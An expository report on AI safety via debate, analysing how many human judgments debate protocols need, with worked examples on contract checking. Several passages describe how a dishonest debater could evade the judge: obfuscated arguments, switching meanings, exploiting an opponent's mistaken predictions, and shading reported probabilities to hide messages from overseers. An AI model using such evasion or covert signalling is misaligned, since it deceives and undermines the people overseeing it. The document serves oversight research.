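# How many human judgments debate protocols need: query counts in doubly-efficient and stochastic-oracle debate

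## Debate, the human judge and what counts as a query

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge decides which side won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained this way would tell the truth even on questions the judge could not settle alone. Human answers are slow and expensive, so later theoretical work has tried to determine how few of them a debate needs. The number depends on the protocol (the fixed rules about who speaks when and how the judge decides) and, to a surprising degree, on what one counts.

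*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long contract. Only human judgment, in the worst case a court's, can settle what a contract means, and errors as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose the contract has 2,000 passages of about 100 words each, and a lawyer can check any one passage in five minutes, given the 300 words of definitions it relies on. Checking the whole contract would then take 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of a lawyer's time, to produce feedback on a single training example. These figures are illustrative, as are this report's own calculations from them.

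### The 2018 game

The original game is zero-sum. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The human reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Debater A says Alaska and debater B says Bali, which sounds warmer. A replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists the beaches, the temperatures or the other destinations. If A had switched to Hawaii halfway through, A should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

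The arguments the two sides could make form a tree, with a branch for every possible reply. If each statement could take ten forms, a debate of six statements would have a million possible endings (own working), but the judge reads only one path of six statements. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater picks its strongest branch at every turn, so the loser would have used a better reply if it had one. The inference therefore depends on how well the debaters argue. Similarly, in the board game Go, a novice can count the score of a finished game between two professionals and learn something about who plays better without understanding the moves.

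To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With no debaters, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With one debater offering a solution, H can handle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them. With two debaters alternating, the outcome under perfect play is the truth value of a formula:

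∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, A has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever B replies, A has a further statement, and so on, until H reads the question q and the whole exchange and sides with A. If the number of turns may grow polynomially, these formulas capture PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, even if the running time is exponential. PSPACE includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

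Irving and colleagues illustrate both the strength of the result and its limitation with the example of counting primes. Suppose A claims to know the exact number of primes below 2ⁿ. A must also split that total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false. B names it, and A has to split that half again. After n rounds the dispute is about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 100 that takes about 100 rounds of easy checking. But an honest A has to know the true count, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100 and infeasible for n = 1,000. The theorem allows this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

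That assumption is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to train real systems. A protocol could satisfy the theorem and still leave the honest side with no way to win except a brute-force search it lacks the compute to run. In slides on their later work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the assumption among four gaps in the 2018 model. The others are that human judgment is noisy, that it is expensive, so queries need to be counted exactly, and that the honest strategy should beat any dishonest one, even one with unlimited computation. On the last point, the 2018 paper offered a hypothesis to test empirically.

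### Human judgment as an oracle

In the 2018 game, the human is the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split that role in two. Their judge, which they call the verifier V, is a fixed set of rules that decides the debate and may consult a person. They model the person as an oracle O that takes a question z, written as a string of l bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle is a black box, so anyone can see its answers but not how it produces them.

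An oracle machine, written M^O, is an ordinary step-by-step program that can also write down a question z and receive the answer O(z) in a single step. For language models, M is a set of natural-language instructions, and O is human judgment together with other outside feedback such as search results. For the contract, M might go through the passages in order, query O on whether each is correct given its definitions, keep track of whether any answer was no, and output 1 if none was.

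The transcript of that computation is a string of T bits. The bit at position t is what M wrote at step t, and the last bit is the output. If M takes one step for each answer and one for each update of the running verdict, T = 4,000 for the contract (own calculation; a real program would also need steps to move text around). Debater A claims that M^O outputs 1 on this contract, and B disputes it.

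Brown-Cohen and colleagues then define a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol. It consists of strategies for the two honest debaters plus the judge's rules, and the symbols mean the following:

- n is the length of the input x, here the contract together with the client's brief.
- P_time is the time an honest debater needs.
- V_time is the time the judge needs.
- q is the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle.
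- c, the completeness, is a guarantee for true claims. If the right answer is yes and A plays honestly, the judge accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- s, the soundness, is a cap for false claims. If the right answer is no and B plays honestly, the judge accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

The definition requires 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. When human answers contain no randomness, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. A debate is doubly efficient when P_time is polynomial in n, V_time is linear in l and at most linear in n, and q grows more slowly than the input or, ideally, stays constant.

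The time limit P_time applies only to the honest side. "Whatever B does" covers an opponent with unlimited computing power, so in a protocol that meets the definition, telling the truth is easier than lying in a precise sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a winning honest strategy exists within the time limit, but this does not imply that training will find it. Their argument for safety is conditional on training succeeding.

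The "right answer" means only what M^O would output. For the contract, that is the verdict a lawyer would reach after 167 hours of checking passage by passage. If lawyers reliably miss a certain kind of trap, the verdict they reach without noticing it still counts as correct in this model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave oracles that err on some questions as an open problem.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

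Papers on debate count several different things, and more than one of them goes by the name "query". On the contract they come out as follows (own working):

| Quantity | What it counts | On the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Judge queries, q | Questions that go to a real person | 1, if the dispute comes down to one passage |
| Bits read | How much of the input and the debate record the judge inspects | 12 bits to learn which of 4,000 steps B disputes, then the contents of that step |
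| Question length, l | How much a person reads to answer once | 400 words, or five minutes |
| Simulated queries | The debaters' own predictions of human answers | 2,000 for each honest debater |

Bits and judge queries can move in opposite directions. Suppose A recorded a fault in passage 900 but then wrote "no faults so far", and B objects to that running verdict. The judge reads 12 bits to find the place and three more for the old verdict, the new answer and the new verdict, for a total of 15 bits and no human answers. If B instead objects to A's predicted answer on passage 900, a lawyer has to answer one question, and the judge passes along about 19,000 bits of text.

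*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the input and debate record that a judge must read to decide correctly, so each query is one bit. The paper presents this number as a measure of the human effort that oversight requires, which is fair if a person does the reading. If a program does it, reading 15 bits takes almost no compute, and the human effort goes into answering whatever the program then has to ask.

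Human time is roughly q multiplied by the time needed to read and answer a question of length l, so a small q means little without a limit on l. "Is this entire contract correct?" is one question, but it takes 167 hours to answer. The oracle model fixes l in advance, so the judge cannot bundle 2,000 passages into one query. But the definition doesn't require l to be short enough for a person to handle quickly. That depends on how M divides the work. If every passage in a contract relied on fifty pages of definitions, q would be the same but the judge would need much more time.

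In a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen explains that only the judge's queries count as human judgments. A debater simulates its own oracle queries by predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in pretraining or during the debates. During training, the judge's queries go to human raters because the debaters have a strong incentive to misreport their predictions. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use no human answers, and people trust A's output as long as B doesn't object.

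These protocols save human time by moving work from the judge to the debaters. Suppose two clauses can conflict even though each looks harmless alone, so M must query every pair of passages. The number of questions then rises from 2,000 to 1,999,000. In a protocol with constant q, a person still answers a question about only one pair, perhaps at twice the length, but each honest debater must predict about a thousand times as many answers (own working). The theorems assume that the debaters can make all these predictions accurately.

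The 2018 paper shows an early form of the same shift. In its one completed experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. An honest agent and a lying agent took turns revealing pixels to it. The judge reached 59.4% accuracy on random pixels and 88.9% when the agents chose them and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance. To choose each pixel, the agents ran 10,000 trial continuations and had the judge score each one, which makes 60,000 consultations over a six-move game (own calculation). This took little compute because the judge was a neural network, but if the judge had been a lawyer, the debaters would have had to predict nearly all of the scores themselves.

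### Relativization, or why there are two debaters

Long before debate, complexity theorists had found ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a single powerful "prover". The theorem IP = PSPACE lets a polynomial-time checker handle the same class of problems as the 2018 debate result, with one untrusted prover and some randomness. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") gives a way to encode the solution to any NP problem so that a checker can meaningfully test it by reading three randomly chosen bits. Applying these results to the contract might seem to make debater B unnecessary.

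The obstacle is the human judge. A result relativizes if it still holds when every party gains access to the same black box, whatever the box contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativize. Complexity theorists had shown by 1994 that both can fail when the computation may consult a black box.

The proof of IP = PSPACE runs into trouble when the statement under test depends on human judgment, because it rewrites that statement as algebra. "x and y" becomes the product xy, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and the variables, which used to be 0 or 1, now range over a large finite set of numbers with its own arithmetic. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so a single random point exposes most false claims.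 But the checker has to evaluate the statement at that point. If part of the statement is "a lawyer would approve this passage", the checker needs the lawyer's opinion of a passage whose bits have values like 5,812, and no such passage exists. The PCP theorem has a similar difficulty, since its encoding starts from an explicit description of the check, and nobody has such a description of the lawyer's judgment.

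A count on the contract suggests that no cleverer encoding will help in the general case. Suppose a lone prover asserts that all 2,000 passages are fine and lies about one. A judge who knows only the lawyer's answers to the questions it asks can do no better than pick passages at random, and needs 1,000 of them for an even chance of finding the bad one (own working). A competing debater who knows where the fault is can point to it, which is the idea behind the protocols that need only one judge query.

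Debate passes the relativization test almost trivially. The formula behind the 2018 theorem already describes a two-player game, and the judge evaluates H only once, at the end, on ordinary statements the players have made. The same proof therefore works unchanged if evaluating H involves consulting a person. Doubly-efficient debate includes the black box in its definitions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) attribute to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team the view that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

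This seems right as a rule of thumb wherever the check depends on human opinion, but it is weaker for parts of a task that a program can verify, such as the arithmetic in a price schedule. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because one box that everybody can consult represents what people can judge but leaves out what an AI system may know and people do not. That gap gives rise to obfuscated arguments, which are bad arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

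Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and that real systems may not meet these conditions. They construct single-prover proofs that work with some kinds of black box. They also report a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such proof can work for every computation. The reason is much the same as in the contract example. When the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, a judge with a single prover has to check them all.

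## Noise-free judgments: one query settles the debate

Debate is simplest when the human judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Real lawyers are less consistent, and noisy answers greatly increase the number of questions needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with consistent answers, the honest side can always win while the human judge answers at most one question. Their theorems state this number as O(1), a constant that does not grow with the task, and the proofs show that the constant is one.

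Suppose a larger contract has 1,024 passages, any two of which might conflict (all figures for this example are this report's own calculations). The program M goes through the pairs in a fixed order, queries the oracle on whether each pair is compatible, and updates a running verdict after every answer. There are 523,776 pairs, so at two steps per pair M takes 1,047,552 steps, just under 2²⁰. A lawyer who needed ten minutes per pair would take about 87,000 hours, or 44 working years.

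Suppose only pair number 300,000 conflicts, and debater A claims that the contract has no conflicts. An honest run of M would record the bad answer at step 599,999 and change the verdict at step 600,000.

### Halving the dispute

The protocol behind Theorem 5.1 uses configurations, which are snapshots of everything in M's memory and its current place in the program at one moment. If everyone already has the text of the contract, a configuration here takes only 23 bits: ten for each of two passage numbers, and one each for the latest answer, the running verdict, and the kind of step that comes next.

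1. A and B agree on the starting configuration. A claims that T steps later M reaches a final configuration with output 1.
2. A states the configuration that M supposedly reaches at the halfway point.
3. B says which half contains a false claim, the run from the start to the middle or the run from the middle to the end.
4. That half becomes the new dispute, and the debaters go back to step 2.
5. When a single step remains, the judge checks that A's configurations are well formed and that M's rules lead from the configuration before the step to the one after it. If the step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks a person.

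(The protocol box in the 2023 preprint swaps the two cases in step 4, evidently a misprint, since the proof needs the debate to continue in the half that B calls false.)

In the example, A first states the configuration after 524,288 steps. M has not yet reached the bad pair, so A can tell the truth, and B picks the second half. The next midpoint is step 786,432. By then the true verdict is "conflict found", but A has to say "no conflict" to stay consistent with its claim, so B picks the first half of what remains. After 20 rounds the dispute is about step 599,999 alone. A says the answer there was "compatible", the judge sends pair 300,000 to a lawyer, who spends ten minutes on it, and A loses.

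If A's claim is true and A plays honestly, A wins. Every configuration A states is the real one, so both halves are true in every round. Whichever half B attacks, the last step passes the check.

If A's claim is false, the dispute begins with a true start and a false end. Whatever middle configuration A states, at least one half must be false, because two true halves would make the whole true. B runs M from the agreed start to the midpoint and compares the result with A's configuration. B picks the first half if A's configuration is wrong and the second half if it is right. Either way, the new dispute is half as long and again has a true start and a false end. A can move the error within the remaining half but can't remove it, so after log₂ T rounds the error lies in a single step.

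An honest A has to run M once. An honest B who reruns M to each midpoint takes T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … steps, a total of less than T (own working). Brown-Cohen and colleagues put both debaters' time at O(T log T), where the extra log T accounts for tracking M's position in memory. That is close to the time needed to solve the problem without a debate.

The judge's time is O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory M uses, because the judge reads about log T full snapshots. In the example, the judge reads 20 snapshots of 23 bits, or 460 bits, plus the text of one question. If M instead keeps all its answers on file, each snapshot grows to about 524,000 bits and the judge reads 10.5 million bits, ten times the length of the whole transcript. A program can do this reading, so a human still answers only one question, but halving is a poor way to save the judge's time when M needs a lot of memory.

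### Referees for outsourced computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that many classical proofs about PSPACE use the halving idea. Computer security researchers had also built working systems on it. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client with a weak computer who gives a job to several cloud servers and wants the right answer even if only one server is honest. Their prototype, Quin, did this for ordinary Windows programs, and they tested it on live cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the approach its usual name.

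*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), which presents a system for outsourcing computations over the Bitcoin ledger, describes Quin's search. When two servers disagree about the result of n steps, the client asks both for their state after n/2 steps. If they agree there, it asks for their state after 3n/4 steps, and if they disagree, after n/4. It continues until it finds a single step where the servers agree on the state before but not after, and checks only that step. The client therefore searches for the error by comparing the two servers' accounts, whereas in debate B points to it.

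The disputed step in Quin is a machine instruction, which the client can check without asking anyone. In debate, the disputed step may be a legal opinion, so checking it can require a human judgment.

Each of Quin's servers also sends a hash, a short fingerprint of its memory, instead of a full snapshot. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), which adapts the method to blockchains, gives the referee's effort as O(k log t + k log s) for t steps and a memory of size s, where k reflects the hash length. With 256-bit hashes, a million steps and half a million bits of memory, that is roughly 10,000 bits, against 10.5 million for full snapshots (own calculation, ignoring constant factors). The saving depends on nobody being able to find two different memories with the same hash. A liar with unlimited computing power could find them, so debate that relied on hashes would lose its guarantee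 against such opponents.

### Cross-examination

Another way to reduce the judge's work is for A to write out the whole transcript before B objects, and for the judge to look up only the disputed part. A can't be allowed to change the transcript afterwards, because A could then always repair the disputed entry and move the error to one that nobody checks.

*Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate research at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this kind of evasion in debates between people. One physics question concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement increases, but this doesn't make the water spill. The debater switched to whichever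 meaning survived the latest challenge, and the switch was hard to expose in a few hundred characters.

Their remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has not seen the later challenge, so it can't tailor its answer to that challenge. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater knows which claim to attack, and if they contradict each other, it can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues report that with debaters of unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. They also suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, or stable pair of strategies for training to settle on, because cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others.

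Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as two permissions. The debaters and the judge may question separate copies of A and B that cannot communicate. With a language model, this only requires running the model again with the earlier messages removed. The judge may also read selected parts of the transcript and skip the rest. Their protocol for Theorem 5.3 then has three steps:

1. A writes out the full transcript of M.
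2. B names one position t where A's entry is supposedly wrong, along with the earlier entries that M reads at that step.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether the entry at t follows from them, asking a person if the step is a question to the oracle. A wins if the entry is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

As written, this protocol uses only the second permission. Separate copies become necessary when answers are noisy and the debaters must flip coins that neither can rig.

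An honest A always wins, because a true transcript has no wrong entry for B to name. If the true output is 0 and A's transcript ends in 1, some entry does not follow from the ones before it, since a transcript in which every entry follows is the true transcript.

B wins only by naming an entry that does not follow from the entries before it. In the example, once A has written "compatible" at step 599,999, every later verdict in A's transcript is "no conflict" where B's own run has "conflict found". In total, 223,778 of A's entries differ from the true ones, but only the entry at 599,999 is wrong given what precedes it. B can find it by taking the earliest difference between the two runs. Everything M reads at that point matches the truth, so M's rules produce the true entry there and A's entry must be wrong (own working).

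The published proof assumes that the judge looks at the right earlier entries. A dishonest B could name the wrong ones and make a correct step look false. In the contract example, the judge can prevent this because M goes through the pairs in a fixed order and the step number alone determines what M reads. For programs whose reading order depends on earlier results, the judge needs another way to check B's list, such as having everyone run a version of M that always reads in a fixed order.

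The debaters' time is again O(T log T). The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of one question, because the judge may have to locate up to l relevant entries, each with an address of about log T bits. M's memory no longer matters. For the million-step contract the two protocols compare as follows (own working):

| | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 20 rounds | One transcript, one objection |
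| What A writes, if M needs little memory | 460 bits | About a million bits |
| What the judge reads, if M needs little memory | 460 bits and one question | A 20-bit position, a few entries and one question |
| What the judge reads, if M keeps all its answers | 10.5 million bits and one question | As above |
| Questions to a person | At most 1 | At most 1 |

The number is "at most" one because a dispute over the running verdict needs no human answer.

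Two competing systems can save human or experimental effort in the same way on tasks that involve no step-by-step program. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study a learner who wants to know which of two models is more accurate when checking a single prediction requires an expensive experiment. For predictions about protein interactions, for example, a check can mean synthesizing the proteins and imaging them. In the basic version, the learner sends a sample of cases to two provers, at least one of them honest, and both report the true values. If their reports differ, the learner runs one experiment on one disputed case. The prover who got that case wrong is dishonest, so the other must be honest, and the learner accepts the honest prover's values for all the other cases. With a single prover, the highest-precision version of the task would require checking almost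 every possible case.

### Why unlimited computing power doesn't help the liar

Both theorems hold against a dishonest debater with any amount of computing power, although the honest debater only has to run M about once. In the example, a dishonest A could look through all 2^1,047,551 possible transcripts that end in 1 and choose the most convincing, but every one of them contains a wrong step. Whichever one A chooses, B runs M, compares the transcripts, and names the earliest difference. More computing power gives A more choice about where to put the error, but it doesn't make the error harder for B to find. When the contract is sound and B is the liar, B won't find a wrong step among the million, however long it searches.

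Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate this as a zero-sum game in which A's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts. Whichever side is right has enough compute to play a strategy that earns the full payoff of 1 against every opponent. They use this result to justify training by self-play, in which a system improves by debating copies of itself.

The guarantee covers computing power, but it depends on B predicting the lawyer correctly on every pair. Suppose B wrongly expects the lawyer to approve pair 300,000, and A knows this. A can write "compatible" there, and B won't object because its own run contains the same mistake. The judge then never asks the question that would have exposed the lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debaters could manage with approximately correct predictions.

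### When the AI also invents the solution

So far the contract has been part of the input, but usually a client has only a brief and wants the AI to write the contract. Theorem 7.1 covers such problems. A first writes down a proposed solution w, called a witness, and the debaters then use the cross-examination protocol on M's check of w. These problems form the class NP^O, which is NP with a solution check that may consult the human-judgment oracle.

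Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The witness is a research plan with a justification for each step. M must check that every step and its justification are clearly correct, then carry out the plan. This could involve many human judgments, such as whether a study has an obvious methodological flaw, but one of them settles the debate.

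The proof carries over directly. If A has a good witness, the check of it succeeds and A wins. If no good witness exists, then M rejects whatever A proposes, and B can find the wrong step in any transcript that claims otherwise. The costs are those of Theorem 5.3. (The statement of Theorem 7.1 puts the debaters' time at O(T), but its proof refers back to Theorem 5.3, where the figure is O(T log T).)

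The time limit applies to an honest debater who already has w. If a good contract depended on 60 yes-or-no drafting choices and only one combination worked, blind search could take 2⁶⁰ attempts, about 10¹⁸, and none of them would count toward the limit (own working). So the theorem shows how to check a solution efficiently, but the AI has to find one using its own abilities.

If A proposes a bad contract, B wins, even when a good contract exists that would meet the brief. This seems acceptable for training a system to draft contracts, since bad drafts should lose, but B's win is not evidence that the brief can't be met.

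### The argument has to be short enough to write

The protocol can use so little human time only if the debaters work through the whole argument in a form people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their theorems apply to computations a human could have verified by reading the full transcript. Nobody has to read it, but a person or a simple rule must be able to judge every step.

This is easy for the contract, since a million bits is about 131 kilobytes. A stricter count that includes copying the text of every question into place, at roughly 38,400 bits each, raises T to about 20 billion. The transcript would then fill 2.5 gigabytes and halving would take 35 rounds, but a lawyer would still answer only one question (own working).

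With 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the halving protocol would need only 100 rounds, and a judge could follow it easily if the snapshots were small. But the honest debaters would have to run about 10³⁰ steps. Their computing power therefore limits the length of the argument long before the judge's capacity does.

This could exclude much of what makes advanced AI useful. A system may reach an answer through quick heuristics learned from an enormous amount of data, and the human-checkable justification could be as long as the data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a reason for optimism, which is that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, any computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a checkable version of the AI's reasoning should exist. But with a slowdown of n¹⁰ and a problem of size 1,000,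 that version would have 10³⁰ steps (own working), which is as unworkable as the exponential case.

Letting B argue without running the whole computation doesn't solve the problem. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who claims a slightly inflated count over a huge range. Each time the range splits in two, the debater spreads the excess evenly over both halves. The opponent knows the total is wrong, but it has only rough estimates for large ranges, so it can't tell which half is wrong and has to guess. If the total is too high by 8 and the range splits 20 times, about 8 of the million smallest ranges have a wrong count, and a guessing opponent has roughly a 1 in 131,000 chance of ending on one of them (own working). An opponent who could run the full count would find one every time. Protocols that write out only the disputed branch of a long argument have the same problem.

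## Noisy judgments: the stochastic-oracle protocol

One query could settle the dispute over the contract because every lawyer would have given the same answer about the disputed pair. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues drops that assumption. Their stochastic oracle answers each question at random, with some fixed probability of yes. This is like picking a person at random and asking for their judgment, which is also how developers model human ratings when they train language models on human feedback. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) spells out that repeated answers to the same question are independent. A second opinion should therefore come from a second person, since the same lawyer would probably repeat the first one.

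### Why one answer no longer settles a dispute

Suppose 60% of lawyers would approve each of 100 passages, and M accepts the contract if at least 75 passages are approved. A real panel would reach 75 about 0.1% of the time. In the noise-free protocol, however, A writes the whole transcript and could record 80 approvals. B could not point to a wrong step, because a lawyer could easily have given any one of those approvals. If B objected to one anyway, the judge would ask a single lawyer, who would side with A 60% of the time (own working).

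So the protocol can't let A choose the answers. Instead, A can report the probability of a yes, and the protocol can draw the answer at random with that probability. This prevents the trick with the 80 approvals, but it allows a less visible one.

Suppose M accepts the 2,000-passage contract only if every passage gets a yes. If 99.94% of lawyers would approve each passage, M accepts with probability 0.9994²⁰⁰⁰, or about 30%. If A reports 99.98% instead, that probability rises to about 67%, and the verdict changes from no to yes. Each report is off by only 0.0004, which is less than 2/T for the 4,000 steps of this program. A judge who asked 100 lawyers about one passage would hear no objection 94% of the time if the true figure were 99.94%, and 98% of the time if it were 99.98% (own working). Almost any sample of that size is consistent with both figures, so the judge would be unlikely to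 detect the error in a single step, even though the errors together change the verdict.

### The Lipschitz constant

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting how sensitive M may be. Let O′ be any other oracle, with slightly different probabilities from O. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

The right-hand side contains the largest shift in any single answer's probability, and the left-hand side is the resulting shift in the verdict's probability. If K = 5 and no answer's probability shifts by more than 0.01, the verdict's probability shifts by less than 0.05.

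K never needs to be more than slightly larger than the number of questions M asks. If every probability changes by at most δ, the answers of the original and changed oracles can be generated from the same random numbers, so that any given answer differs with probability at most δ. A run with m questions then has a different outcome with probability at most mδ (own working). Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise note that K is at most of order T for every program.

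Some computations really are that fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics for a yes-or-no survey, the mean and the XOR, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. Small errors hardly affect the mean. But if each of 1,000 answers is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of getting the correct XOR is within one part in a billion of 50% (own working). They think it is almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, because any estimate of what people think contains small errors. This argument is persuasive for the XOR, but less so for the contract that must pass every check, because that is an ordinary thing to want.

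Theorem 6.2 then covers any question that a K-Lipschitz program M decides in T steps, where "decides" means that M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no. For every such question there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which

- the honest debater needs time O(K²T log T),
- the judge needs time O(K² + l log T), where l is the length of one question,
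- the judge puts O(K²) questions to people,
- completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5.

The number of human answers doesn't depend on T except through K.

### The protocol

A claims that M accepts with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up. The debate then builds the transcript one bit at a time.

1. A reports p̂, the probability that the next bit is 1 given the transcript so far.
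2. A separate copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The two numbers are added and the whole part dropped, so 0.73 and 0.61 give 0.34.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B may abort if it thinks A has broken the rules. If not, the debate moves on to the next bit.

If B aborts over a question to the oracle, the judge collects r independent human answers to that question, where r is of order K² with a very large constant factor. A wins if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by less than 1/(4d), and B wins otherwise. If B never aborts, the judge's decision is the last bit of the transcript.

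Step 2 uses copies so that A's number is picked without seeing B's. If B's number is uniformly random, the sum is then uniformly random too, whatever A's copy picks, even if it always answers 0.10. Either side can therefore guarantee a fair draw on its own, so rigging the draw would require both sides to cooperate.

As in the noise-free protocol, a dispute over a mechanical step needs no human answer, so a debate uses either r human answers or none.

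Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the caffeine question again, but now the researcher supplies the plan. The plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and statistically analyze what remains. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for the oracle. Suppose A reports that 3/4 of people would see a flaw in a certain study, and the draw comes out yes, so A leaves the study out. If B aborts here, the judge sends the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

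B can dispute the figure of 3/4 but not the exclusion itself. In another debate about the same literature, the draw would keep the study with probability 1/4. If the plan's conclusion depended entirely on this one study, K would be very small, about 1, but the conclusion would still differ from debate to debate (own working). This is because K measures how much errors in the probabilities affect the verdict, not how divided people are.

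### Why small lies do no harm

If B never aborts, each bit was drawn with the probability that A reported, so the finished transcript is a random run of M with the true oracle O replaced by an oracle O′ that uses A's reported probabilities. If every report is within 1/d of the true probability, the Lipschitz condition limits the shift in the verdict's probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150. This holds even if A skews every report in the same direction.

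B therefore only has to catch reports that are off by nearly 1/d or more. To do so, B simulates enough human answers at each step to estimate the true probability, and aborts if A's report differs from its own estimate by at least 1/(2d). Three cases cover everything a dishonest A can do at a given step:

- If A is off by less than 3/(8d), B almost never aborts, and the error is small enough to ignore.
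- If A is off by between 3/(8d) and 3/(4d), B may or may not abort. If it does, the judge rules against A with probability above 98%. If it doesn't, the error is still below 1/d.
- If A is off by 3/(4d) or more, B almost certainly aborts, and the judge again rules against A with probability above 98%.

An honest A also works from simulated answers, and its reports are almost always within 1/(8d) of the true value. The judge's sample mean is within 1/(8d) of that value with probability at least 98%. When both are this close, they differ by less than the allowed 1/(4d), so B gains little by aborting without cause.

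The debaters have to be right at all T steps, so each of their estimates can fail with probability at most 1/(50T), which is why their running time includes a log T. The judge samples at only one step and can accept a 2% chance of error. A longer argument therefore requires more simulated answers but no more human ones.

The guarantees of 3/5 and 2/5 are weak mostly because of M. If M accepts a true claim with probability only 2/3, an honest A who makes no mistakes still loses about a third of the time. From that 2/3, the proof subtracts 1/150 for the substitute oracle, then multiplies by 49/50 twice, once for the debaters' estimates and once for the judge's sample. The result is 0.634, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. For a false claim, the bound is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5. If M gave the right answer almost every time, the same inequalities would imply that an honest A wins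 at least 95% of debates and a dishonest A at most 7% (own working). Where M is less decisive, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

The published proof seems to have one gap, which is easy to repair. The substitute oracle needs a single probability for each question, but if M asks the same question twice, a dishonest A can report a different probability each time and base the second on the first answer. Suppose M asks an evenly split question twice and accepts if the answers differ. An oracle whose fixed probability is off by δ shifts the acceptance probability by only 2δ². If A instead reports ½ + δ after a no and ½ − δ after a yes, the shift is δ, which is much larger when δ is small. Numbering the questions ("second opinion on clause 17") makes each one distinct and closes the gap, provided K is then computed with the numbered questions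 (own working).

The tolerance also lets A vary its reports for purposes other than winning. Holland and colleagues analyze a debater that shades its reports slightly up or down to convey information about some hidden matter unrelated to the debate. Small enough shading doesn't affect the outcome, but it matters if people reading the transcript can be influenced by more than the verdict. Each round conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the cross-examiner look for persistent one-sided deviations over a window of many rounds, which requires extra work from the judge.

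### When the AI also writes the solution

Theorem 7.2 extends the result to problems where A also proposes the solution, with the same resource requirements and guarantees as Theorem 6.2. These problems form the class MA^O. If the right answer is yes, some solution w makes M accept with probability above 2/3, and if it is no, no w makes M accept with probability 1/3 or more. A writes down w, and the debaters run the stochastic protocol on M's check of it.

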